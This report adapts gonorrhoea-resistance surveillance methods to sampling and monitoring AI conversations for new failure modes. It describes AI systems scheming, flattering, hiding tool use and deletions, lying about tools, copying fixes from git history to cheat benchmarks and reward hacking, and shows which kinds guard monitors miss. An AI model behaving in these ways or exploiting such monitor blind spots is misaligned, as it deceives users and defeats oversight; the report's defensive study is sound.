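More checking costs more but leaves fewer people harmed before detection. Hicks and colleagues assume that a laboratory test costs $20 and that a treatment failure costs $10,000 or $100,000, including the infections it leads to. If a fraction *f* of cases is tested, an average of 1/*f* cases occur before the first detection, fewer than the 3/*f* needed for 95% confidence. Testing 3% of American gonorrhoea cases would cost about $333,000 a year, and about 33 treatment failures would occur before each new variant was detected. Those failures would also cost about $333,000 at $10,000 each, but ten times as much at $100,000 each, which would justify more testing.

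If a variant is growing, accepting later detection can greatly reduce the sequencing needed each week. Wohl, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Sample size calculations for pathogen variant surveillance*, considered a COVID-19 variant that starts with one infection in 10,000 and grows at about 0.1 a day. A 95% chance of finding it within 30 days takes 1,106 sequences a week. By day 47 it would make up 1% of infections, and finding it by then takes 196 a week. Whoever runs the surveillance has to decide whether finding the variant 17 days earlier is worth more than five times as much sequencing each week.

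Hicks and colleagues count the cost of tests only from the variant's first appearance until its detection. An AI developer has to pay for reviews all year, including the months when nothing new is wrong. If it has *V* conversations a year, pays *c* for each review, and meets *k* new failure modes a year that each do harm worth *h* per case, its expected yearly cost is

V f c + k h / f

and the cheapest sampling fraction is the square root of *kh*/(*Vc*). Suppose a review costs $1, one new failure mode appears each month, and each case does $1,000 of harm. With 10 million conversations a day, the best fraction is about 0.18%, or 18,000 reviews a day. Reviews would then cost about $6.6 million a year, and so would the harm. If each case did $100,000 of harm, the best fraction would be ten times higher, not a hundred times, because of the square root. That is some comfort, since any figure for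 *h* is largely a guess.

These calculations leave out other ways of finding the failure. Hicks and colleagues accept that noticing patients whose treatment has failed may sometimes be more practical than mass testing. Similarly, users will probably notice deleted files themselves, but they are much less likely to notice that an agent broke an instruction and hid it, so random checks are more useful for catching hidden violations.

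### Where AI traffic breaks the assumptions

Hicks and colleagues assume random sampling, which they admit is difficult even for gonorrhoea. Privacy rules and customer contracts prevent some AI conversations from being sampled at all.

The rule also assumes that each case has an independent chance of being caught. This can hold even when cases cluster, as long as reviewers choose conversations individually. But if, for convenience, they choose 0.3% of business customers and read everything those customers' agents did, a failure confined to one customer has a 0.3% chance of being detected, however many cases there are.

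OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless failure in which its models started to mention goblins and other creatures in their metaphors. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, because training had rewarded creature metaphors in that personality. A random sample of 30,000 responses would include only about 750 Nerdy ones. If the whole sample were clean, the rule of three would exclude rates above one in 10,000 for ChatGPT as a whole, but only rates above one in 250 for Nerdy responses.

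Reviewers' mistakes can cluster too, and this is more serious. If reviewers miss cases at random, doubling the number of reviews makes up for a 50% recognition rate. But if they reliably recognise half of all failure modes and never recognise the other half, a new one has at most a 50% chance of detection, however many conversations they review. Most reviewers would be copies of the same model, so they seem likely to miss the same failure modes. A developer could test for this by planting known failures of many kinds in the review queue and recording the recognition rate for each kind.

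A model that answers a request safely once may still answer it harmfully another time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when asked each one once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when asked each one 10,000 times. Rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The failure rate can therefore jump with no change to the model, for example because a prompt becomes popular online, so an upper limit on the failure rate calculated from last month's traffic may no longer hold.

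The formula also assumes instant testing. In practice, laboratories test in batches and AI reviewers build up a backlog. With no growth, a two-day delay in every review in the earlier table would add 20 cases to the 1,000. It would add about 240 at a growth rate of 0.1 a day and about 1,750 at 0.5. A small sample read the same day could therefore be better than a large one read at the end of the week, at least for failures that spread fast.

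Finally, Hicks and colleagues treat one detected case as enough. This works for resistance because a laboratory can confirm it from a single isolate. With AI, the first case may look like a one-off mistake. If a team waits until it has seen three similar cases, then at a sampling fraction of 0.3%, about 2,100 cases must occur, rather than 1,000, for a 95% chance of seeing enough. The developer could instead rerun the first suspicious conversation, but a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs could take about 30,000 reruns to reproduce. Angell and colleagues were able to estimate probabilities of that order from 500 samples. They altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. This method requires access to the model's internals and a program that can recognise the harm, so it can help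 measure a suspected failure but not notice a new one.

Some failures are visible only as a change in a rate. OpenAI points out that one goblin in an answer is charming, and its staff recognised a pattern only when they counted and found that use of the word had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Measuring a rate takes far more checks than finding one case. By the standard formula that Wohl and colleagues use, estimating a rate of about one in 10,000 to within a quarter of its value takes some 615,000 reviews, or about 20 days' worth at 30,000 a day, whereas 30,000 reviews would probably be enough to find one case. OpenAI could avoid these reviews by searching its traffic for a word. No single word identifies flattery or hidden disobedience, so a developer that wants to know whether they are increasing will have to do the reviews.

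## Which conversations to check

The sampling formulas assume that every case has the same chance of review, which is rarely true in resistance surveillance. Health agencies pick a limited number of sentinel sites, partly for practical reasons, and then have to work out which patients those sites miss. An AI developer can choose among conversations more freely than CDC can choose among patients, but its choices can bias the results in similar ways.

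### How health agencies choose sites

Under WHO's *GLASS manual for antimicrobial resistance surveillance in common bacteria causing human infection* (2023), each country should start with at least one surveillance site and add more, aiming for a balance of regions, demographic groups and income levels. The sites should include both hospitals and outpatient clinics. Every site needs staff who can recognise infections, a reliable laboratory and a way to send in data, so the requirements favour well-equipped places from the start.

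According to Kirkcaldy, Harvey and colleagues, in *Neisseria gonorrhoeae Antimicrobial Susceptibility Surveillance*, the American gonorrhoea project exists to detect changes in resistance. It was never meant to represent the whole country. Resistant strains seem to have come mostly from abroad, often from East Asia, so CDC favoured ports of entry and transit hubs. Health departments compete for funding to take part. CDC's *Gonococcal Isolate Surveillance Project (GISP) and Enhanced GISP (eGISP) Protocol* (2022) also requires participating clinics to grow bacteria routinely, which most clinics no longer do.

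The project samples men because their urethral infections usually cause symptoms that bring them to a clinic. Earlier research found that isolates from men who have sex with women were a good guide to resistance in women. Each site aims to supply at least 300 isolates a year, but in 2023 clinics in 30 health departments supplied 3,502, an average of about 117 per department. CDC lists ten sites that had taken part continuously since 1987.

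Favouring ports of entry skews the sample towards the West, which in 2014 supplied 40.0% of isolates but had 24.9% of reported cases among men. The South supplied 23.4% of isolates and had 41.4% of cases. That year, 19.2% of all isolates and 27.3% of those from the West were resistant to ciprofloxacin, a fluoroquinolone. Weighting the regions by their share of cases would lower the national figure to about 17%, assuming the Midwest and Northeast split the remaining cases in the same proportion as the remaining isolates. Overestimating resistance by about two percentage points seems acceptable in return for earlier warning, since resistance to several drugs had appeared in Hawaii and California before spreading east.

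Azithromycin, which doctors then gave together with ceftriaxone, didn't follow this pattern. The share of isolates with reduced susceptibility rose from 0.6% in 2013 to 2.5% in 2014, with the largest increase in the Midwest. Kirkcaldy and colleagues suggest that heavy American use of azithromycin for other illnesses, such as respiratory infections, may have contributed. The share rose in every region, so checking only western clinics would have revealed an increase but missed the region where it was largest.

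### Who never reaches the sample

Gonorrhoea in the throat usually causes no symptoms, so a project that samples men with urethral symptoms will mostly miss it. *Antimicrobial Susceptibility of Urogenital and Extragenital Neisseria gonorrhoeae Isolates* (Quilter, St Cyr and colleagues, 2021) compared infections at different body sites in men who have sex with men. It found reduced susceptibility to ceftriaxone in 0.67% of throat isolates and 0.18% of urethral ones. Each percentage represents only about seven isolates with reduced susceptibility, so the size of the gap is uncertain. According to CDC's *Combatting Antimicrobial Resistant Gonorrhea and Other STIs (CARGOS)*, the project that absorbed the old one in August 2024 now requires throat samples from both men and women.

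Other cases turn up in places the project doesn't cover. CDC's *AMR Gonorrhea* (2023) reports the first American infection with resistance or reduced susceptibility to six of the seven drugs on the project's panel. The patient had gone to a primary care clinic in Massachusetts, a state with no site in the project that year. The Massachusetts Department of Public Health's *Additional Cases of Ceftriaxone-Non-Susceptible Gonorrhea in Massachusetts* (2025) describes two more patients, who went to gynaecology offices in 2025 with infections that had reduced susceptibility to ceftriaxone. The state found these two because their clinicians had ordered cultures and Massachusetts requires laboratories to send it their gonorrhoea isolates. Sentinel sites therefore need to be backed by a second system that can detect an unusual case from anywhere.

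### Why sparse testing and high resistance go together

WHO's *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report 2025* (2025) draws on more than 23 million laboratory-confirmed infections in 104 countries. For 95 of those countries, it compares resistance levels in bloodstream infections with surveillance coverage, the number of infections with resistance test results per million people. The correlation was −0.74, so countries that tested less tended to report more resistance.

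Part of this may be real. Doctors without a laboratory to identify which drug will work often prescribe broad-spectrum antibiotics as a precaution, which encourages resistance. Infection control may also be poor where laboratories are lacking. Resistance had a similar correlation, −0.77, with an index of access to essential health services.

But countries with little testing often get their data from a few large hospitals, whose patients have severe infections and may already have had several treatments fail. Suppose that in each of two countries, 10% of infections treated in the community and 40% of those treated in large hospitals are resistant. If the first country takes 90% of its samples from the community and the rest from large hospitals, it will report 13% resistance. If the second tests only in large hospitals, it will report 40%. WHO also found that published studies often gave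 higher figures than the surveillance data, probably because many took place in such hospitals.

The correlation can't show how much each explanation contributes, because a weak health system would produce both more resistance and less testing. To find out, WHO recommends occasional national surveys alongside routine surveillance. Survey staff choose sites that represent the country and test the patients there who meet a case definition, rather than only those whose doctors ordered a test. If a survey finds much less resistance than the routine data, the routine sampling exaggerated resistance.

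An AI developer that reads only conversations with a complaint or a monitor's flag is like a country that tests for antimicrobial resistance only in large hospitals. The failure rate it measures will look high. If it then starts reading ordinary conversations as well, the rate will fall even though the model hasn't changed.

### Choosing by patient or by lineage

Random sampling avoids this bias but wastes effort on cases that are nearly all alike. Hicks, Kissler and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted surveillance strategies for efficient detection of novel antibiotic resistance variants*, tested whether choosing isolates more deliberately would find rare resistance sooner. They used 4,778 gonorrhoea isolates with sequenced genomes, in five collections from New York, the Australian state of Victoria, Europe, Japan and New Zealand. In each simulation, they drew isolates one at a time until they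 reached one with a particular rare variant. They ran 100 simulations for every combination of strategy, collection and variant.

Choosing by type of patient didn't reliably help. Alternating between men and women, between groups with different sexual behaviour, between body sites or between regions never beat random sampling, and sometimes did worse. In Europe, one mutation linked to azithromycin resistance was most common in Malta and Greece and absent from Denmark, and the reverse was true of another. Picking patients who had recently had sex overseas found two variants faster, but the third occurred only in people whose recent sex was local. Any of these groups might be the right one to watch for some variant, but nobody would know which in advance.

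Spreading the sample across genetic lineages worked much better. Hicks and colleagues grouped isolates whose DNA differed at no more than 134 positions, and after drawing from one group they didn't return to it until they had drawn from all the others. This stopped them from repeatedly testing near-copies of the same strain. The method outperformed random sampling for several resistance variants and, in every collection that contained them, for all four variants that could help the bacteria escape diagnostic tests.

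Sampling evenly across the groups did significantly worse than random sampling in one case. In the Japanese collection, three of 244 isolates (about 1.2%) had a certain mutation, but all three belonged to large groups in which most isolates lacked it. An even draw had only about a 0.5% chance of finding one. With a stricter limit of 50 differences, the chance would have been 2.0%. A cruder grouping method that compares only a few genes gave inconsistent results, and for several variants it was worse than random sampling.

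Repeatedly choosing the isolate most different from those already drawn did not work either. It found some variants quickly but others much more slowly than random sampling, because it used so many tests on unusual isolates. Testing only bacteria that already had a mutation for ciprofloxacin resistance was more useful. This found cefixime resistance and reduced susceptibility to ceftriaxone faster in every collection where they occurred.

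These results all come from one species, and the variants may already have been spreading for years when the isolates were collected. Hicks and colleagues point out that a variant's first cases could follow a different pattern. Their approach also requires sequencing every candidate's genome before choosing which ones to test, and this is expensive for bacteria. The AI equivalent is much cheaper because a developer can have a small model label every stored conversation.

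### A sampling plan for AI

The gonorrhoea results suggest, by analogy, a way to sample AI conversations, though language models may not behave like bacteria in the respects that matter. The developer would group conversations by what the user wanted and by what the model did, then spread part of its reviews evenly over the groups. Grouping by task alone would be too crude, because it would put an agent that edits the tests so that they pass in the same group as the many that fix the bug.

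It also makes sense to spread some reviews across users grouped by language or customer type, because some failures depend on who the user is. For example, flattery probably does more harm to someone who is isolated than to someone checking a spreadsheet. But experience with patient groups suggests that a developer shouldn't rely on user groups alone.

Suppose a model has a million conversations a day, which fall into 1,000 clusters of very different sizes, and a new failure affects 50 of those conversations. The developer can review 3,000 conversations a day. The table shows the developer's chance of reviewing at least one of the 50 cases that day, depending on where they are.

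| How the developer uses 3,000 reviews | All 50 in a cluster of 100 conversations | All 50 in a cluster of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | 14% | 14% |
| Three from each cluster | 88% | 0.15% |
| Two from each cluster, 1,000 at random | 76% | 5% |

The second column shows the case that favours spreading the sample, and the third shows the Japanese exception. A mixed sample loses a little of the advantage in small clusters but keeps some chance of finding a failure hidden in a large one. Finer clusters would also help find that failure, but each extra cluster uses up reviews.

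The random portion also lets the developer estimate how common a failure is. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from people's real conversations with chatbots over time, uses this kind of split. It first drew 1,169 usable messages to reflect ordinary use, and only 40 of them required the model to remember something from earlier. It then searched the remaining messages and added 364 more that needed memory. It calculates rates only from the first sample, which puts messages that need memory at 3.4% of the total. Pooling the two samples would have given 26%.

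Some conversations deserve extra reviews:

- **New model versions.** Updates are the AI equivalent of ports of entry, so the extra reviews should start within hours of release.
- **Long agent runs.** An agent that takes 500 steps has more chances to go wrong than one that takes five, and an early mistake can affect everything after it.
- **Deployments with wide permissions.** An agent that can delete databases or send money may fail no more often than others, but each failure costs more, which under the earlier cost formula justifies a higher sampling fraction.

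A developer could also copy the ciprofloxacin shortcut by checking more conversations from deployments where the model has already failed in some other way. Whatever it prioritizes, it should still check some of the remaining conversations, because the next failure may grow fastest somewhere that looked less risky, as azithromycin resistance did.

Research on AI so far offers only indirect support. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) describes an automated auditor that learns from each round of test conversations and nudges the model's wording towards a chosen behaviour. It did better than the baseline auditor in 30 of 32 combinations of model and behaviour. This is encouraging for targeted search, but the auditor generates its own conversations and needs the target behaviour specified in advance.

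*PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for generating examples of a rare behaviour in the proportions in which the model would naturally produce them. No method was both efficient and faithful to those proportions, even for behaviours simple enough for a text search to recognise. A targeted search may therefore show that a failure can happen but misrepresent how it usually happens, which is another reason to keep a random sample.

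Neither study involves choosing among real conversations. A developer with stored transcripts could test its sampling plan by repeating the gonorrhoea experiment with old failures. For example, OpenAI could take traffic from the weeks when its models began mentioning goblins, simulate each sampling strategy 100 times, and count the reviews needed to find the first conversation that mentions one. The test should include failures that were first found through user complaints or by accident, because using only those that existing sampling caught would favour the existing method.

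### Traffic the developer cannot see

A developer can sample only what reaches its servers and stays there long enough to read. Much use of AI doesn't meet that condition.

| Use | What the developer can see | What might partly replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded open-weight models | Usually nothing, including how many people use them | Volunteer deployers and reports from users |
| Customers whose contracts allow no data retention | Conversations pass through its servers, but it keeps no copy | Automated checks during the conversation that store only a count, if the contract permits |
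| Models on a customer's own premises | Whatever the customer chooses to share | Reviews by the customer's staff, using the developer's criteria |

How much it matters that some use cannot be checked depends on where a failure occurs. If 30% of use cannot be checked and the failure is equally common everywhere, a sample designed to find it within 1,000 cases will find it within about 1,430. If the failure occurs only in that 30%, no amount of sampling elsewhere will find it. The second possibility is serious because customers who refuse data retention are likely to be unusual. Hospitals, law firms and defence contractors have good reasons to keep their data private, and they give models different work from the average user. Failures may be most common among such customers, just as resistance may be most common in countries that do little testing.

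Volunteer sentinel deployers could fill some of the gap. For example, a hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines could agree to keep full records of a fixed number of sessions each month and review them against a shared case definition. Going by the gonorrhoea project, the agreement would have to set the rule for selecting sessions before anyone knows which ones went wrong, and require complete records, as CDC requires cultures. It would probably also have to include funding, since health departments receive federal money to take part in the project.

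Software can pick sessions at random as they begin, with almost no effort. This is better than copying the clinics' rule of taking the first 25, because the first 25 sessions of a month might all come from the night shift, or from before an update.

Volunteers will still differ from everyone else. According to Kirkcaldy and colleagues, publicly funded sexual health clinics tend to adopt new treatment advice more quickly than other providers. Firms that volunteer to have their AI systems watched may likewise write clearer instructions and install corrected versions sooner. Their failure rates would then understate the national rate. Their data could still show that a failure exists and, if the group of volunteers stays the same, whether it is becoming more common. But a firm might leave the scheme when its results become embarrassing, so any published trend should be accompanied by a list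 of the volunteers that left.

### The privacy cost

Reading people's conversations intrudes on their privacy even when nothing leaks. A developer that fully reviewed 30,000 conversations a day would read about 11 million a year, nearly all of them harmless. Most users would presumably prefer a program to do most of the reading. The program's notes can still reveal private matters, so the developer should limit who can search them.

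Under this sampling plan, a conversation in a small cluster is more likely to be read than one in a large cluster. In the example above, taking three conversations from every cluster means reading 3% of a cluster of 100 but 0.003% of a cluster of 100,000. Small clusters will include people who write in rare languages or ask about rare diseases, who may also be the easiest to identify. The developer could merge small clusters on sensitive subjects or limit how often it reviews any one user, but either step would make some failures harder to find. I expect the added privacy to be worth that drawback for medical questions to an ordinary chatbot, but less so for an agent that can change prescriptions.

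The gonorrhoea project protects patients' privacy by dividing up the information. Clinics send CDC details such as age, HIV status and recent travel, but no names. The CDC protocol requires a laboratory that confirms a worrying result to alert both CDC and the clinic within 24 hours, and the clinic knows who the patient is. An AI deployer could do the same by giving reviewers a code in place of each user's identity and keeping the key that links codes to users. The deployer's agreement to take part doesn't mean its users have consented, so it should tell them that reviewers may read some sessions.

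Removing every link to the user would protect privacy better but would rule out any follow-up. In one of the 2025 Massachusetts cases, health workers traced the patient's partner, who had no symptoms and whose throat sample had tested positive but never grown in culture. They could treat the partner only because someone still knew whom to contact. Reviewers who find that an agent has hidden a deletion will also need a way to reach the person whose files it deleted.

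## Finding failures no detector was built for

A well-chosen sample of conversations is useful only if the monitor can detect the failures in it. Like a test for known resistance genes, a monitor built for known failures can look reliable while it misses more and more. Suppose a hospital has 100 resistant infections in one year, and 95 of them carry a gene that the test looks for. A few years later it has 200, but still only 95 carry that gene. The test now misses more than half of the resistant infections, but the laboratory still reports 95 a year, and the test still passes when staff check it on stored bacteria that carry the gene.

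An AI developer can mislead itself in the same way if it scores its monitor only on further examples of known failures. When a new kind of failure spreads, the score stays high and the number of alerts hardly changes.

### How far detection falls

Measuring how well a monitor finds unknown failures is hard, because anyone who writes a test for a failure already knows about it. Commercial monitors may also have seen similar examples in training. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) addressed this by training their own monitors on a deliberately narrow set of about 85,000 conversations, labelled safe or unsafe, that excluded seven kinds of failure.

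They then built a test set for each of the seven. They took some examples from existing collections of insecure code and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and generated most of the rest. For three of the seven kinds, the users' messages came from the same source as the training data and only the model's final answer was unusual, so a monitor couldn't succeed just by flagging strange requests. They also used a language model to check the training data for leaks. It usually flagged under 1% of conversations, and most of those were false positives.

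The main monitors were guard models, language models trained to estimate the probability that a conversation is unsafe. Feng and colleagues set each monitor's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of safe conversations of a familiar kind. The table shows the share of failures detected by a guard model built on Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model from Google.

| Kind of failure | Guard model alone | With two novelty detectors |
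|---|---|---|
| Familiar from training | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |

The guard model's reported average detection rate of 38.8% includes the familiar failures. Over the seven new kinds alone, the average is 31.3%. If half of a deployed model's failures were of new kinds, a monitor with these detection rates would catch about 61% of all failures but would still score 91% on its developer's own tests.

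Two of the three worst results are for failures that resemble hidden disobedience. In the training data, tool calls always worked and the conversations containing them were labelled safe, so the guard model seems to have learned to treat tool calls as a sign of safety.

A novelty detector measures how much a conversation differs from the training data, whether or not it looks harmful. One of the two in the table uses perplexity, which is higher when a language model predicts the text poorly. This works for flattery, which contains many unusual words, but one false sentence about a tool barely changes the average over a long conversation. The other detector measures how far the guard model's activations, its internal numerical states, are from their usual range.

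Novelty detectors also flag harmless conversations merely because they are new. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model alone flagged none of them, but adding the activation detector raised the share flagged to 98.4%. Adding just 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data cut this to 7.6%. Staff could therefore reduce such alarms quickly, but each new language or product might bring another burst, on top of the false alarms that any monitor for a rare failure produces.

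Simpler remedies did not help much. Combining five guard models worked slightly worse than using one, because they made nearly the same mistakes. Adding other kinds of failure to the training data clearly improved detection of scheming and hidden tool use, but made little difference for most other failures. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), which contains 1,505 labelled examples of misbehaviour, similarly found that training a monitor on known failures mainly improved its detection of similar ones.

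Commercial monitors should do better than 31%, because they are larger and trained on much more varied data, and bigger models detected more in the benchmark. But a developer can't use its monitor's score on known failures to predict how much better the monitor would do.

### Asking what looks odd

An obvious alternative is to show the whole transcript to a strong model and ask whether anything looks wrong, but the model can miss the problem. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example. A coding agent had to fix a known software bug. It ran a standard command that lists a project's past changes, found the official fix and copied it. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action of this kind, the model called it "a routine investigation step" and recognised the problem only after reading a report of the exploit.

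The command is routine in ordinary work. It was cheating here only because the test was meant to show whether the agent could write the fix itself. A reviewer, human or machine, therefore needs to know the purpose of the task as well as what the agent did. We can't infer from this single example how often strong models miss such cases.

A reviewing model can also report too many problems. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), a model that has to criticise every conversation will find something to criticise, however small. It may describe simple agreement with the user as "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic advises researchers to let the model answer that nothing is notable.

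Reviewers looking for misalignment would probably learn more by asking what the user requested, what the model did, what it said it had done, and whether anything explains the differences. These questions don't specify a particular failure, but they focus reviewers on the model's conduct rather than on alarming topics.

### Grouping conversations by theme

Some problems are visible only across many conversations. In 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a tool for finding such patterns without having staff read the conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain the steps:

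1. A model answers a set question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out personal details.
2. Software converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and groups similar ones.
3. A model writes a title and summary for each group.
4. Clio drops groups that come from too few accounts, and a model removes any whose summary contains private information.
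5. Analysts browse the remaining groups on a map, from broad themes down to narrow ones.

Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. On nearly 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, it recovered the right category 94% of the time.

Analysts used Clio to find weaknesses in Anthropic's existing detectors. A model scored conversations for how concerning they were, and analysts looked for high-scoring groups of conversations that the detectors rarely flagged. The detectors often missed sexual content when the user had asked for a translation. In a group about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes, they had flagged only 31% of conversations. Analysts also used Clio to find a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules.

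These examples are all of misuse, which is easier to find than misalignment by grouping users' requests. To find misalignment, the first step would have to identify what the model did. Anthropic cautions that the original accuracy tests covered only conversation topics, not judgements of the model's behaviour.

Clio is also weak at finding rare failures. For safety work, Anthropic turns off the minimum group size and lets authorised staff trace results to accounts, but Clio might still scatter the few cases of a rare failure among groups about different tasks. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behaviour and can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

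Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. In 2026 the company let researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each use the tool to study about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic (2026) reports that some questions worked well on public chat data but produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic. Such errors are hard to catch because nobody reads the underlying conversations.

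Two runs on the same data also produce different groups, so a group that seems to have doubled since last month may not have grown. Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and using the groups to understand what those categories contain. A surveillance team could treat an odd group as a lead, write a case definition for it, and then count cases in a random sample.

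Clio's privacy protection also has limits. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested their own copy of Clio on artificial medical chats and showed that an outsider could sometimes extract private information. However, auditors could not identify anyone from the data that Anthropic released.

### Comparing models and versions

Grouping is more useful when there is something to compare the groups with. Hodoscope, a tool built by Zhong and colleagues, divides each agent's work into single actions and has a model summarise each one without project details. It then places similar actions near each other on a map and highlights areas where one model's actions are more common than other models'. A person looks at a few examples from each highlighted area and decides whether they are a problem.

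The researchers tried this on Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that someone has deleted from a project. One model, MiniMax-M2.5, stood out because it often browsed the project's history, which still contained the deleted code. The model was copying that code. Nobody had known of this loophole. After the benchmark's maintainers closed it, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

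Hodoscope can also rank actions for review. In tests on three benchmarks, reviewers following its ranking would reach the first confirmed case after an average of one, three and four actions, compared with six, 29 and 91 in random order. The comparison between groups accounted for most of the gain on only one of the benchmarks. On the other two, reviewers would do about as well with a ranking that favoured dense areas of the map without comparing groups.

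A developer could use the same approach to compare this week's model with last week's, or one customer's agents with everyone else's. However, a failure equally common in both groups will not stand out. A harmless change can also look suspicious if people have started using the new version for different work.

Giving both versions the same requests removes that second problem. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, propose running one request many times, sorting the answers into types and comparing how often each type occurs. This needs no access to the model's internals, so a customer or regulator could do it too. One of their measures is the total variation distance, where *p* and *q* are the shares of answers of each type *i* before and after a change:

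D = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Suppose an agent reports a failed software test in 90% of runs and omits it in 10%. After an update, it reports the failure in 80% of runs, omits it in 15%, and claims the test passed in 5%. The total variation distance between the two distributions is half the sum of the absolute changes, (10 + 5 + 5) / 2 = 10 percentage points.

With 100 runs of each version, a difference that large would be fairly good evidence of a change, since two samples from the unchanged agent would differ by only about 3% on average. But a new lie that appears in one run out of 10,000 would add just 0.01% to the distance, and 100 runs would almost certainly not include it. The distance also doesn't show whether a change is bad, so someone still has to read the answers. Garcia-Lorite and Merino tested their method on classifying borrowers and recommending music albums, not on misalignment.

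### Reading the model's internal activations

A model's activations may change in a recognisable way when it misbehaves, even if its text looks normal. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) monitored activations for signs of emergent misalignment. This happens when training on a narrow task, such as giving bad medical advice, also makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions.

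They chose seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. To find a direction for each trait, they compared the model's activations under instructions to show the trait with those under instructions to do the opposite. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the activations had moved in each direction. A statistical model fitted to earlier training runs predicted the rate of misaligned answers from these movements, and a prediction above 6% raised an alarm.

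The team tested the monitor on 468 checkpoints, which are states of a model saved during training. It missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints (4 of 217) and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the safe ones (5 of 251). All five false alarms came from training runs that later became dangerous.

These figures are impressive, but they come from fine-tuning small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, not from live traffic. The method judges a whole checkpoint and can't identify a conversation that went wrong. It also gives little early warning. In four of 24 dangerous runs, the alarm came before the model's behaviour changed. It came at the same checkpoint in 16 and later in four. The method's advantage is that it takes fewer resources than testing the model's behaviour every few steps.

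The monitor also depends heavily on the examples used to calibrate it. It missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints when the researchers left the harmful-advice data and one other important dataset out of the calibration. It missed about 22% when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on. On one larger model, it missed every dangerous checkpoint before recalibration and 16.4% afterwards. It was also unreliable on models that started out misaligned. A developer that lets customers fine-tune its models could use such a monitor to screen the results, but would still need another way to find unfamiliar failures.

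*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) comes closer to live monitoring because it reads activations while a model is writing its answer. It looks for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. The monitor learned from one normally trained model and one trained entirely on reward hacking. It was then tested on models trained on new mixtures of the two kinds of data, but the failure was still the one it had learned to detect. Measured against GPT-4o's verdicts on the finished answers, its F1 score ranged from 0.76 to 0.95, where 1 is the best possible and both misses and false alarms lower the score.

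### What developers have found in their own records

OpenAI has published the most detailed account of a search for new failures before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take real ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a user message. The new model then writes the next reply. An automated auditor searches these replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and other models count the known kinds. After release, the team repeats the measurements on real traffic to check its forecasts.

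The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The team knew of only one significant new misalignment in that traffic, which it calls calculator hacking. GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. The auditor later found this failure in replayed conversations, so replay could have revealed it before release. This is encouraging, but the evidence is a single, fairly common failure found in hindsight.

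For GPT-5.4, the auditor found no new kind of misalignment in real traffic. The team had expected to detect only failures that occur in at least about 0.003% of conversations. In a model with 10 million conversations a day, a failure just below that rate could still occur about 300 times a day.

Replay was better at predicting whether a known problem would become more common than at predicting how common it would be. Among problems whose rate changed by at least half, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, while OpenAI's older tests, based on difficult prompts, got seven right. But for GPT-5.4, its forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming nothing would change. It predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors arose because replay did not reproduce the real software environment closely enough.

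Agents are harder to replay because their tools act on real files and services, where an unreleased model could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had worked with coding agents. The simulator had access to the original session and a copy of the code from that time. With these aids, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without them, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. OpenAI says it has started using replay alongside its other checks before release.

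Anthropic has published figures for a much larger search, but it knew what it was looking for. In several cybersecurity tests, the instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs that a model had reached the internet, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents again and no others as severe. The transcripts came from sources such as tests and training, so the result can't be used to estimate how often such incidents occur in customers' conversations. It does show why developers should keep records, which let staff look for earlier cases once someone has noticed a failure.

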